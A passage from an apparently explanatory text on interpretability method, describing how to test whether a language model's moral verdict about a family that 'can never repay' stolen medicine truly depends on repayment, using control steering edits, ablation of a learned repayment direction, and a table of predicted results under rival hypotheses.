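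The edit about the corner swaps one neutral detail for another, while "can never repay" is bad news. One general direction moves every kind of judgement, so any bad news might make the model less favourable. A second comparison should therefore add bad news that is irrelevant to the judgement, such as changing "the rain will stop later" to "the rain will never stop". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference starts at 2.0 and falls to 1.9 after the edit about the corner and to 1.2 after the edit about repayment. With only these two results, the repayment edit looks clearly successful. If the edit about rain lowers the preference to 1.3, however, only 0.1 of the fall is specific to repayment.

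Even a large specific effect would not answer the objection about new information, so the experiment also needs an ablation. The researcher could build a repayment direction $v$ from many pairs of cases that differ only in whether the family can repay, and check that it also distinguishes the cases in new pairs. Removing $v$ from the activation in the medicine case takes away whatever the model had represented about repayment without adding anything. As a control, the researcher makes the same removal in a case that doesn't involve repayment.

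| Intervention | Repayment influenced the verdict | The model only reacts to the edit | Any disturbance lowers the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer with "can never repay" | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Steer with an irrelevant edit of equal size | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Remove the repayment direction in the medicine case | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Remove a random direction, changing the activation by the same amount | Little change | Little change | Falls |
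| Remove the repayment direction where repayment never comes up | Little change | Little change | Little change, as there is little to remove |

The third row separates an operative reason from a mere reaction to the edit. That test could still miss an operative reason if the model has another sufficient reason for its verdict, or if information about repayment reaches the answer through another layer or position. Repeating the removal across several layers would reduce the latter risk.

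The same removal can test why repayment matters. If the preference falls just as much when the shop was about to throw the medicine away, repayment affects the verdict in some way other than making the shop's loss temporary, for instance by making the family seem respectable.

Researchers could sensibly try this test first on the model trained to judge by promises alone. Editing or removing that model's representation of the promise should change the verdict. Editing or removing its representation of the child's life should not, however prominently the model's explanation mentions the child's life. Researchers could count how often the test gives the right result in these known cases before relying on its result about repayment.
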